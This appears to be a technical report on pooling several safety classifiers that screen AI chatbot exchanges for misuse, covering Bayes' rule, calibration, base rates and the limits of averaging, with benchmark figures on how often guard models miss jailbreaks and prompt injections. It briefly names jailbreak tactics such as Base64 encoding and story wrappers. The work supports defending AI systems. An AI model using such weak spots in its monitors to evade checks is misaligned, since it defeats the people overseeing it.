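# Combining safety classifiers when one of them is far more informative than the rest

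## What is being combined, and what makes one classifier near-decisive?

A safety classifier is a model or rule that scores an exchange with an AI system for harmful use. Companies that serve large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run these classifiers alongside the model because training it to refuse harmful requests does not stop every determined user. Many services run several classifiers on the same exchange and must use their scores together to decide whether to allow the exchange, block it, or escalate it to a slower, more expensive check. If one classifier is far more informative than the rest, a rule that treats them all equally can let the weaker scores outweigh the best one.

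The classifiers are of very different kinds. Guard models are language models, usually small, that developers train only to recognise harmful text. A general-purpose language model can do the same job without special training if the operator sends it the exchange with an instruction to output 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. A probe is a far smaller classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, which are numbers that model computes anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The simplest classifier is an exact-match rule, which flags a text or file that matches an entry on a list.

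*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a working combination that Anthropic built around Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalations ended in a flag. Ensembles are also used in safety testing. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) uses several fine-tuned safety models to grade chatbots' responses, and people rate a small share of the responses as a check.

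### What one classifier contributes

In this report, each classifier gives an input a score between 0 and 1 and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. An operator needs both rates to judge how strongly a flag indicates a harmful input. Dividing the first by the second gives the flag's likelihood ratio. If a classifier flags 90% of harmful inputs and 1% of benign ones, that ratio is 90, meaning a flag is 90 times as probable on a harmful input as on a benign one. A pass also has a likelihood ratio, in this case (1 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.01), or about 0.1. A result with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. The likelihood ratio of a raw score is defined similarly, as how often that score occurs on harmful inputs relative to benign ones.

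The probability that a flagged exchange is harmful depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are harmful. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, the odds of harm before the flag are 1 to 999. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 raises them to 90 to 999, a probability of only about 8%.

### Adding up the evidence

Write H for the hypothesis that the exchange is harmful and s₁ to sₙ for the classifiers' scores. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of harm by a likelihood ratio for the whole set of scores:

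$$\frac{P(H \mid s_1,\dots,s_n)}{P(\text{not }H \mid s_1,\dots,s_n)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \cdot \frac{P(s_1,\dots,s_n \mid H)}{P(s_1,\dots,s_n \mid \text{not }H)}$$

The last factor is hard to estimate, because it depends on how often each combination of scores occurs. Conditional independence makes it manageable. This is the assumption that the classifiers' scores are unrelated once one knows whether the input is harmful. The joint ratio then splits into a product of separate ratios, one for each classifier, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

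$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln \mathrm{LR}_i$$

Here p is the probability of harm given all the scores, π is the base rate and LRᵢ is the likelihood ratio of classifier i's score. The quantity ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds, or logit, of p. It is zero at p = 0.5 and unbounded as p nears 0 or 1. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.2 to the log-odds, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, even though the second change in p is only 0.009.

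Suppose classifiers A, B and C return 0.99, 0.30 and 0.20, the base rate is 50%, and the scores are calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. The prior log-odds are then zero, and each classifier's log likelihood ratio is the log-odds of its score: 4.60 for A, −0.85 for B and −1.39 for C. The sum is 2.36, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91. If A returns 0.9999 instead, its contribution rises to 9.21, the sum to 6.98 and the probability to 0.999. B and C together subtract 2.23 in both cases, which raises the chance that the exchange is benign from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 12 in the first case, and from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 1,070 in the second. As long as the assumptions hold, 0.91 and 0.999 are the right answers, and any other rule for combining these three scores should be judged against them.

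The example uses a 50% base rate to keep the arithmetic simple. At any other base rate, the prior log-odds must be subtracted from each classifier's log-odds before summing, or the sum counts the base rate once for every classifier. If one input in 1,000 is harmful and the example's likelihood ratios stay the same, the combined probability is about 1% when A's ratio is 99 and about 52% when it is 9,999.

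Conditional independence is the less plausible assumption, because classifiers trained on the same data tend to miss the same things. If B's score added no information once C's was known, the right answer in the first case would be 0.96, and the simple sum would have counted the same evidence twice. Cunningham and colleagues compared how similarly their classifiers ranked a set of jailbreak attempts (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards). The probe and the fine-tuned language model agreed less closely than two fine-tuned language models did, which is some reason to combine different kinds of classifier. But weaker correlation does not make classifiers independent, so the Bayes figures for A, B and C remain an idealisation.

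### From a probability to a decision

Whether 0.91 is enough to block depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let M be the cost of a missed harm and F the cost of a false refusal. Allowing the exchange has an expected cost of pM, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Blocking is cheaper whenever

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed harm and a false refusal are equally bad, the system should refuse when the probability of harm exceeds 0.5. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad, that threshold falls to 0.01. Escalation makes sense when the expected losses from refusing and from complying both exceed the loss from taking a closer look, provided that the closer look is reliable.

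People who work on these systems disagree about how to weigh misses against false flags. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post presenting a benchmark of safety classifiers, argues that in safety-critical settings a miss is much riskier than an occasional false flag. One commenter replies that most deployments are not safety-critical, and that refusals of benign requests are a terrible experience for users, who would notice them even at 99% accuracy. Both could be right, because M is very different for a nerve-agent recipe than for a rude limerick.

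In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) choose the threshold for detecting cyberattacks that minimises a weighted average of error rates. The weights are 50 for false positives in ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on benign questions about security. Each weight reflects how many inputs the rate applies to as well as how bad the error is. Because attacks are rare, the first two weights don't imply that a false refusal is ten times worse than a missed attack. Their ratio is (1 − π)F to πM, where π is the share of prompts that are attacks, F is how bad a false refusal is and M is how bad a missed attack is. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack (an invented figure), a ratio of 10 would mean that a missed attack is about 100 times as bad as a false refusal.

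The same ratio sets the threshold for flagging an input. With ordinary traffic as the benign class, flagging an input when the likelihood ratio of its score exceeds 10 minimises the weighted error. In the first version of the example, the combined ratio for A, B and C is 99 × 0.43 × 0.25, or about 10.6, so the input would narrowly exceed the threshold.

### Confident and informative

A confidence-varying classifier returns scores near 0 or 1 on some inputs and intermediate scores on others. Kramár and colleagues use this behaviour to build a cascade, in which a classifier that takes little compute determines which inputs go to one that takes more. Their system passes a prompt if the first classifier, a probe, scores it below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and otherwise sends it to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified about 8% of the prompts,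 the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide.

A near-decisive classifier is one whose likelihood ratio, on some verdicts, outweighs any combination of scores the others could plausibly return. Suppose that B and C never return less than 0.05 on any input. Two scores of 0.05 subtract 5.9 from the log-odds. If A returns 0.99, it adds only 4.6, and the combined probability falls to 0.22. If A returns 0.9999, the combined probability is still 0.97. By this definition, A is near-decisive at 0.9999 but not at 0.99. Whether the operator can then skip B and C also depends on the costs. Exact-match rules are often near-decisive in one direction only, since a match with a list of known illegal files is enough to decide the case, while the absence of a match is almost no evidence.

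How informative a classifier is depends on how well its scores correspond to harm, which can't be determined from how confident a score is. A classifier that returned 0.99 on every input would be as confident as A, but its likelihood ratio would be exactly 1, so its scores would provide no information about harm.

### How unequal real classifiers are

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports one of the first independent comparisons of misuse detectors. Its benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plainly worded prompts, split equally between benign, borderline and harmful, with the harmful ones spread evenly over eleven categories. It also has more than 5,000 adversarial versions, which hide a request in an encoding such as Base64, wrap it in a story, or come from an attacker model that refines its wording automatically. In January and February 2025 the team tested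 five specialised products and six general-purpose models, each model with a short instruction to output 0 or 1. Avoiding false positives counted for half of the overall score, and detection on plain prompts and on adversarial prompts counted for a quarter each.

All six general models scored higher than all five products, from GPT-4 at 0.926 down to Mistral Large at 0.825. Mistral Large only narrowly beat NVIDIA's NeMo, which scored 0.820 and was itself an older general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. The spread was much wider on plain harmful prompts, where GPT-4 detected about 87%, Lakera Guard 66.5%, Meta's Prompt Guard 4.9% and LLM Guard 0.2%. (The paper's summary table seems to have its two detection columns switched; these figures are the ones that match its breakdown by category.) GPT-4 also helped label the prompts, which may have raised its scores a little.

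LLM Guard and Prompt Guard target jailbreaks, so their near-zero detection of plain requests is a less serious failure than it looks, and LLM Guard did detect 79.9% of the adversarial prompts. But the post reports that most of the specialised products flag anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The BELLS score leaves out benign requests in jailbreak form, and without a false-positive rate on those, we can't tell how far the 79.9% reflects detection of harmful content rather than of the template. The team also tried a vote among GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5, which raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%. That pilot used only 100 prompts, harmful and benign together, so the gain represents only a few prompts.

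The successor benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), supplies the missing rate and partly reverses the ranking. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers. On plain harmful requests, the specialised guard models have caught up. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B leads with 94.9% detection, not significantly different from the best general model, gpt-oss-120b. Detection rates still vary as widely as before, with Google's ShieldGemma-2B at 18.3%. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 benign prompts, but 300 prompts are too few to show that it is near-decisive. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate extends to 1.3%, so the data are compatible with a likelihood ratio as low as about 70. Supporting a ratio like that of A at 0.9999 would take roughly 30,000 benign prompts without a single false positive.

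On jailbreaks, Waibl and colleagues count a benign request in a jailbreak wrapper as benign, and there some impressive detection rates lose most of their meaning. Dividing the published rates gives these likelihood ratios:

| Classifier and inputs | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Ratio of a flag | Ratio of a pass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompts | 87% | 1.5% | 58 | 0.14 | Mariaccia and colleagues |
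| Prompt Guard, plain prompts | 4.9% | 0.6% | 8 | 0.96 | Mariaccia and colleagues |
| Lakera Guard, jailbreak sets | 95.3% | 81.9% | 1.2 | 0.26 | Waibl and colleagues |
| PIGuard, jailbreak sets | 72.7% | 58.5% | 1.2 | 0.66 | Waibl and colleagues |
| PIGuard, prompt-injection sets | 92.1% | 0.3% | about 300 | 0.08 | Waibl and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks against ordinary prompts | 91.4% | 0.3% | about 300 | 0.09 | Kramár and colleagues |
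| Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks against benign security questions | 91.4% | 14.1% | 6.5 | 0.10 | Kramár and colleagues |
| Probe, attacks against ordinary prompts | 91.4% | 0.7% | 130 | 0.09 | Kramár and colleagues |
| Probe, attacks against benign security questions | 91.4% | 6.7% | 14 | 0.09 | Kramár and colleagues |

The ratios are rough, since some of the rates are averages over several datasets and the smallest false-positive rates are based on few cases. Even so, a flag from Lakera Guard, which has the highest jailbreak detection rate in BELLS-O, would raise a 50% suspicion only to 54%. A pass from it is more informative. With Prompt Guard on plain prompts, a flag is more informative than a pass, but flags are so rare that the usual pass barely changes the odds.

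PIGuard's flag has a likelihood ratio of about 300 to 1 for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker slips into the text a model processes) but tells us almost nothing about jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a similar ratio when attacks are compared with ordinary traffic, but loses nearly all of it when they are compared with harmless security questions, such as a student's question about a famous data breach. Flash is more informative than the probe on ordinary prompts and less informative on security questions. Whether a classifier is near-decisive therefore depends on the kind of input. An operator who measured Flash only on ordinary traffic would give it far too much authority over security questions, where benign and harmful prompts look most alike.

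## Do the classifiers answer the same question on the same scale?

Adding the log likelihood ratios of A, B and C gave a 0.91 probability of harm. That result is right only if all three classifiers detect the same harm and a score of 0.30 from B means the same as a score of 0.30 from A. Real ensembles often meet neither condition, so an operator should check the target and scale of every classifier before choosing a pooling rule.

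### Same harm or different harms

When two classifiers target the same harm, a low score from one is evidence against that harm even when the other scores high. If their scores are conditionally independent, their log likelihood ratios add. But if one classifier covers chemical weapons and the other covers self-harm, a low self-harm score is no evidence about nerve agents, and adding its log likelihood ratio would wrongly lower the combined score.

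To derive the right rule, suppose that every harmful exchange involves exactly one of K kinds of harm, that kind k makes up a share wₖ of harmful traffic, and that classifier k responds only to kind k. If harm k is present, all the other classifiers behave as they would on a benign exchange. Their terms cancel when we compare the two cases, which leaves only classifier k's own ratio, LRₖ. Harmful traffic as a whole is a mixture of the K kinds, so the log likelihood ratio for harm of any kind is

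$$\ln \mathrm{LR} = \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathrm{LR}_k$$

The log of this sum is never below the log of its largest term and never more than ln K above it (2.3 for ten classifiers), so the rule behaves much like taking the maximum.

Suppose ten classifiers screen an exchange. One flags it with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and the other nine pass it with a ratio of 0.1 each. If all ten target the same harm, the combined ratio is 1,000 × 0.1⁹, or one in a million, and the flag was almost certainly a mistake. If they cover ten equally common harms, the combined ratio is about 100 in favour of harm. Averaging the ten log ratios gives a ratio of 0.25, mild evidence that the exchange is benign. That is far too weak if the classifiers target the same harm, and if they target different harms, it points the wrong way because the nine passes outweigh the one relevant flag.

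The misses may also differ in cost. Let πₖ be the share of all traffic that involves harm k, Mₖ the cost of missing it, π₀ the benign share and F the cost of a false refusal. Blocking is then cheaper whenever

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k M_k\,\mathrm{LR}_k > \pi_0 F$$

so a very rare harm can deserve a large weight if missing it would be a catastrophe. The price of a maximum-like rule is that false alarms accumulate. If ten classifiers each flag 1% of benign inputs independently, and any flag blocks the exchange, the system blocks 9.6% of benign inputs. Keeping the total near 1% requires thresholds about ten times as strict.

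*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) uses a similar formula inside a single classifier, ResponseGuard, which is a guard model for assistants that handle images as well as text. ResponseGuard compares an exchange with four learned reference points for harmful content and two for safe content. Within each group, it takes the log of the average exponentiated similarity, a smooth version of the maximum, so that the reference points can cover distinct kinds of harm. Na did not test this formula against a plain average or a hard maximum, so the paper offers a precedent for the rule but gives no evidence that it works better.

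Many ensembles lie between the two cases, with several classifiers for some harms and one for others. The operator can then add the log ratios within each kind of harm and combine the totals with the weighted sum.

However, a classifier's label doesn't reliably indicate what it measures. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, gave three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, a response consisting of a single space. A blank response is harmless whatever the prompt, but the average probability of "safe" was about 63% after safe prompts and only 16% to 29% after unsafe ones. These response classifiers are partly classifying the prompt, so adding their log ratios to those of a prompt classifier would count some evidence twice. The simplest check is to run every classifier on a separate labelled set for each kind of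 harm and see which scores change.

### How to measure and repair calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how poorly calibrated a classifier is. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Some testers instead bin predictions by the predicted probability of harm and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of examples that are harmful. Zero is a perfect score. Because the gaps are absolute, ECE does not show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

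The common fixes all need labelled inputs that the classifier did not train on. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by one number, T, chosen to make the labels as probable as possible. A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. If A needs a T of 2, its score of 0.9999 becomes 0.99, and A is no longer nearly decisive. In a sum of log-odds, dividing A's contribution by T is the same as giving A a weight of 1/T, so the choice of temperature also sets how much influence A has.

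Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, so it can shift scores as well as stretch them. Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives a correction of this form. It assumes that the classifier's log-odds, ℓ, follow normal distributions with the same spread on harmful and benign inputs:

$$\ell^{*} = \kappa(\ell - b) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell_0, \qquad \kappa = \frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

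Here ℓ₀ is the log-odds of the base rate, μ is half the distance between the two class means, σ² is the variance within each class, and b is how far the midpoint of the means lies from ℓ₀. Suppose a classifier's log-odds average +4 on harmful inputs and −4 on benign ones, with a standard deviation of 4 within each class and a base rate of 50%. Then κ is 0.5, and the operator should halve the classifier's log-odds.

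Kahn's formula shrinks an overconfident score towards the base rate, while temperature scaling shrinks it towards 0.5. The difference is large when harm is rare. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a score of 0.01 is no evidence either way, but a temperature of 2 turns it into 0.09, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favour of harm. The operator should therefore subtract the base rate's log-odds before scaling.

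Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm. It sorts the labelled inputs by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the larger harmful share. Each final group's harmful share becomes its calibrated probability. The method can correct any distortion that keeps the order of scores, but it is unreliable where there are few labelled inputs. If the top group contains 20 inputs and all of them are harmful, it returns a probability of exactly 1, whose log-odds are infinite. Any system that adds log-odds therefore has to cap such values.

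### How far off guard models are

Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine open guard models from 2023 and 2024 on twelve benchmarks. Average ECE ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% on prompts, and from 11.4% (MD-Judge) to 28.0% on responses. Most scores from WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard fell in the top tenth of the confidence range, but the models were not accurate enough to justify that confidence. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses written by the language model Qwen and 39.4% on those written by Zephyr, so no single correction would suit both.

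Classifiers can also be underconfident. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% and an F1 score (a combination of detection rate and the share of flags that are correct) of 92.8%. With an F1 that high, at most about 13% of verdicts can be wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most about 13 of the 35 points of ECE. If both figures are right, most of the calibration error must be underconfidence, and shrinking the scores would make it worse.

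Liu and colleagues' repairs helped only a little. They fitted each temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to the others, which lowered WildGuard's average ECE on prompts to 14.0% and raised MD-Judge's on responses to 14.5%. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It treats the score of a blank input as the classifier's bias and removes it from every other score. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method adds 5.3 to the log-odds of harm for every prompt, and WildGuard's average ECE rose to 24.1%.

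Newer guard models do better on some tests. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, LLaDA-Guard, to measure how well the label "unsafe" explains a text compared with the label "safe". The difference between the text's log-likelihoods under the two labels estimates the log likelihood ratio, which is the quantity a Bayes sum adds. LLaDA-Guard's average ECE was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, though its own developers made the comparison.

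Na reports an ECE of 4.3% for ResponseGuard and 1.5% after temperature scaling. A competing guard that writes out its reasoning before each verdict put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which leaves almost nothing to rescale. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training for semantic robustness that cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but after this training Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of 23% to 29% on BeaverTails, one of the response benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used.

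The worst figures come from a test of prompt injection detection with many unfamiliar attacks. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on 47,611 inputs. The larger version missed 93% of the attacks and gave those it missed an average attack probability of 0.011. Jev, a commercial model which its developer trained to return calibrated probabilities, had an expected calibration error of 54%. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that supplied some of these inputs, reports much lower errors for two detectors fine-tuned for the task.

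| Classifier | ECE as released | ECE after temperature scaling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5% | 26.3% | Liu and colleagues |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4% | 14.5% | Liu and colleagues |
| ResponseGuard | 4.3% | 1.5% | Na |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 82.1% | 57.1% | Lan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 with an instruction | 22.1% | 26.9% | Lan and colleagues |
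| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 1.1% | 0.5% | *PIDS-Bench* |

The rows come from different test sets, so only comparisons within a row are safe. ECE also depends on the mix of attacks and benign inputs. In the test by Lan and colleagues, 88% of inputs were attacks, so a classifier that returned 0.88 for every input would have had an ECE near zero, even though its scores couldn't tell the two apart. Prompt Guard 2's poor result can't be blamed on this mix, because it flagged 6.8% of attacks and 10% of benign inputs. Its flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 and was weak evidence *against* an attack. An ensemble that added Prompt Guard 2's log-odds would have moved in the wrong direction on every flag.

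Temperature scaling can't fix that, because it never moves a score across 0.5 or changes the order of inputs. In PIDS-Bench, it halved the fine-tuned DeBERTa's ECE, but the model's false-positive rate on difficult benign prompts stayed at 38%.

### The base rate behind a score

Even a perfectly calibrated score is calibrated for some particular base rate. Treating B's 0.30 and C's 0.20 as evidence against harm was correct only at a base rate of 50%. Suppose instead that all three classifiers are calibrated for traffic in which 1% of exchanges are harmful. The prior odds are 1 to 99, and dividing each score's odds by them gives its likelihood ratio:

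| Classifier | Score | Ratio if calibrated at 50% harm | Ratio if calibrated at 1% harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 99 | 9,801 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.43 | 42 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 25 |

B has raised the probability of harm from 1% to 30%, and C has raised it to 20%. What looked like dissent is support for A. Kahn gives the general formula for N independent, calibrated classifiers with log-odds ℓ₁ to ℓ_N:

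$$\ell = (1-N)\,\ell_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i$$

Kahn notes that accounts of this rule often leave out the first term. Here that term is −2 × −4.60, or +9.19, and it raises the total from 2.36 to 11.55. Including it lowers the probability that the exchange is benign from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 100,000.

LLaDA-Guard turns its likelihood ratio into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. A score of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9, which implies a probability of harm below 1% in traffic where one exchange in 1,000 is harmful. To adjust a score for a different base rate, the operator converts it to log-odds, subtracts the log-odds of the old base rate and adds those of the new one. An operator who doesn't know the old base rate can instead measure how often each range of scores occurs on harmful and on benign inputs.

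This correction assumes that only the proportion of harm has changed and that benign inputs look the same as before. The assumption about benign inputs can fail badly. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a detector that reads a model's internal activations, on four language models. For each model, they set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts, using 200 prompts from a curated collection. The same thresholds flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts from another dataset. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because ten flags among 200 prompts are compatible with a true rate of at most about 9%. On Llama 2, MTK detected 96.5% of attacks at this threshold, so the likelihood ratio of its flag was about 4 on real prompts, rather than the 19 implied by the intended 5% rate.

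### How many benign inputs an extreme claim needs

Whether A is near-decisive depends on a very low false-positive rate, and low rates take a lot of data to establish. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent benign inputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

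This is why certifying a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 benign inputs. One false alarm among them raises the requirement to about 47,000. The 1.3% bound given earlier for Qwen3Guard is slightly above 3/300 because it comes from a two-sided interval.

The inputs must also be independent. Tehabsim and colleagues found that one published set of attack prompts repeated the same request with different suffixes, so they built 850 prompts with distinct requests. A benign test set with that much repetition would support a far weaker claim than its size suggests. Labelling errors also limit what a test set can show. If one in 1,000 supposedly benign inputs is actually harmful, a perfect classifier would appear to make 30 false alarms in 30,000 inputs, and more data of the same quality would not show that its true false-alarm rate is lower.

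An operator can bound the false-positive rate from real traffic without labelling any exchanges, because a classifier's false alarms can't outnumber its flags. Anthropic's combined system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in its month-long trial. As long as nearly all that traffic was benign, the system's false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. Assuming a detection rate of 90%, the likelihood ratio of a flag would be at least about 1,800. The operator still has to measure the actual detection rate on attacks.

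### Calibrating before or after pooling

An operator could calibrate each classifier before pooling, or pool the raw scores and calibrate only the result. If the final calibration preserves the order of the pooled scores, it can't correct exchanges that pooling ranked wrongly. Suppose that A is calibrated and that another classifier, D, returns log-odds four times too large. On one exchange A returns +3 and D returns −4, and on a second A returns −1 and D returns +4. The raw sums are −1 and +3, so the second exchange looks more dangerous. If the operator divides D's log-odds by four before adding, the sums are +2 and 0, and the first exchange looks more dangerous.

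Astronomers have run a large trial of calibrating classifiers before combining them. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine E*, searched images from the Euclid space telescope for strong gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of more distant ones into several images. Like serious misuse, lenses are rare, making up about 1 in 2,200 galaxies in the calibration data. Eight neural networks scored roughly a million galaxies, and about 1,000 volunteers classified 115,000 of them. The team calibrated each classifier by isotonic regression on half of the data. It then combined the probabilities with Bayes' rule, correcting for the base rate and treating the classifiers as independent.

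Calibration automatically kept the probabilities from the two weakest networks low, because even their highest-scoring galaxies included few lenses. Low probabilities still counted as evidence because of the base-rate correction. A calibrated score of 1% is a likelihood ratio of 22 here, and three independent scores of 1% would raise the probability of a lens to 83%.

At the threshold that found half of the known lenses, 52% of the galaxies that the full ensemble selected were lenses, compared with 7.3% for the best single network. Averaging the raw scores of three of the better networks performed much worse than the individual networks. The full ensemble and this average differ in both calibration and pooling rule, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gain came from calibration.

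The volunteers were by far the strongest classifier. On a random sample of galaxies, 68% of their selections were lenses, compared with 52% of the ensemble's at the same detection rate, though the estimate is noisy because the sample contained few lenses. The ensemble's main advantage was that it could rank galaxies no volunteer had seen. For a future search in which volunteers inspect the networks' 100,000 top-ranked galaxies, the team projects about 3,900 lenses in the ensemble's top 5,000, compared with 3,500 in the top 5,000 ranked by the volunteers' scores alone.

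The pooled probability can be miscalibrated even if each classifier is calibrated first. A linear pool of calibrated classifiers tends to be underconfident, while a Bayes sum, which assumes independence, is overconfident if the classifiers share errors. The scores of the two best Euclid networks had a rank correlation of 0.56 on data that were almost all non-lenses, so the independence assumption did not hold. A second calibration, fitted to the combined score on fresh labelled data, can correct the final probability without changing the ranking.

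## What does linear pooling do with a near-certain verdict?

Once the classifiers' scores share a target and a scale, the simplest way to merge them is to average them. A linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the classifiers' probabilities:

$$p_{\mathrm{lin}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,p_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) describes linear pooling as by far the most popular way to combine such forecasts. It works poorly when one classifier is nearly certain and the others are not.

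### The ceiling

Let w be A's weight and q the weighted average of the other classifiers' scores. The pool is then

$$p_{\mathrm{lin}} = w\,p_A + (1-w)\,q$$

Since A's score can't exceed 1, the pooled score can't exceed A's weight, w, when the other classifiers all return zero. With equal weights this limit is 1/n, so in an ensemble of ten, a score of 1 from A and zeros from the other nine give 0.1. Similarly, if the others all return 1, A can't bring the pooled score below 1 − w.

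In the running example, A, B and C return 0.99, 0.30 and 0.20. A linear pool with equal weights gives 0.497, while Bayes' rule gives 0.91. If A returns 0.9999 instead, the linear pool rises only to 0.500, while Bayes' rule gives 0.999. A logarithmic pool with equal weights gives 0.69 in the first case and 0.91 in the second. Raising A from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds 4.6 to its log-odds, but it moves the linear pool only as much as raising A from 0.5000 to 0.5099 would. Even if A returned exactly 1, the pool would reach only 0.5, so with these scores from B and C, an operator who blocks above 0.5 would allow the exchange whatever A returned.

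Giving A more weight helps, but no single weight matches Bayes' rule in every case. Matching it takes a weight of about 0.897 when A returns 0.99 and about 0.999 when A returns 0.9999. A weight of 0.999 leaves B and C with almost no influence. If A then returned 0.5 and B and C both returned 0.95, the pool would give 0.50, while Bayes' rule would give 0.997.

### Lowering the threshold

A low pooled score needn't matter if the operator can simply lower the threshold. That works as long as B and C return the same scores on every exchange, because the pool then rises and falls with A alone. On real traffic their scores vary, and very different exchanges end up with the same average:

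| Scores of A, B and C | Linear pool | Right answer if the classifiers are independent | Right answer if B and C add nothing to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.505 | 0.9999 |
| 0.34, 0.34, 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The right answers assume calibrated scores and a base rate of 50%. Averaging loses A's certainty before the threshold is applied, so no threshold on the linear pool can separate the first two exchanges, and any threshold low enough to block the first also blocks the third, which is less likely to be harmful on either assumption.

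Lowering the threshold to 0.33 so that A alone can trigger a block also lets either weaker classifier, B or C, trigger one with a score of 0.99. If B or C flagged as many benign requests in jailbreak form as Lakera Guard does, the operator would wrongly block many of them.

### Why the average of calibrated scores is underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting proved that a weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two of them have positive weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays too far from 0 and 1.

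A short calculation shows where the error comes from. Let Y be 1 if the exchange is harmful and 0 if it is benign, write p for the pool, and let E stand for the average over all exchanges. Calibration of classifier i implies that E[Y pᵢ] = E[pᵢ²]. Taking the weighted average over the classifiers gives

$$E[Y p] = \sum_i w_i\,E[p_i^2] = E[p^2] + E\Big[\sum_i w_i\,(p_i - p)^2\Big]$$

If the pool were also calibrated, E[Yp] would equal E[p²] and the last term, D, would be zero. D measures how much the classifiers disagree, so it is zero only if they always return the same score. The best straight-line prediction of harm from the pooled score has a slope of 1 + D/Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of the pooled score. When the classifiers disagree, this slope is above 1, so the true chance of harm tends to lie further from the base rate than the pooled score does.

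Suppose that half of all exchanges are harmful and that two calibrated, conditionally independent classifiers each return either 0.8 or 0.2. When both return 0.8, the average is 0.8, but 16 in 17 of those exchanges (94%) are harmful. When both return 0.2, the average is 0.2, but only 1 in 17 is harmful. When they disagree, the average is 0.5, which is correct. Here D is 0.0288 and the variance of the average is 0.0612, so the slope is 1.47.

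Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution:

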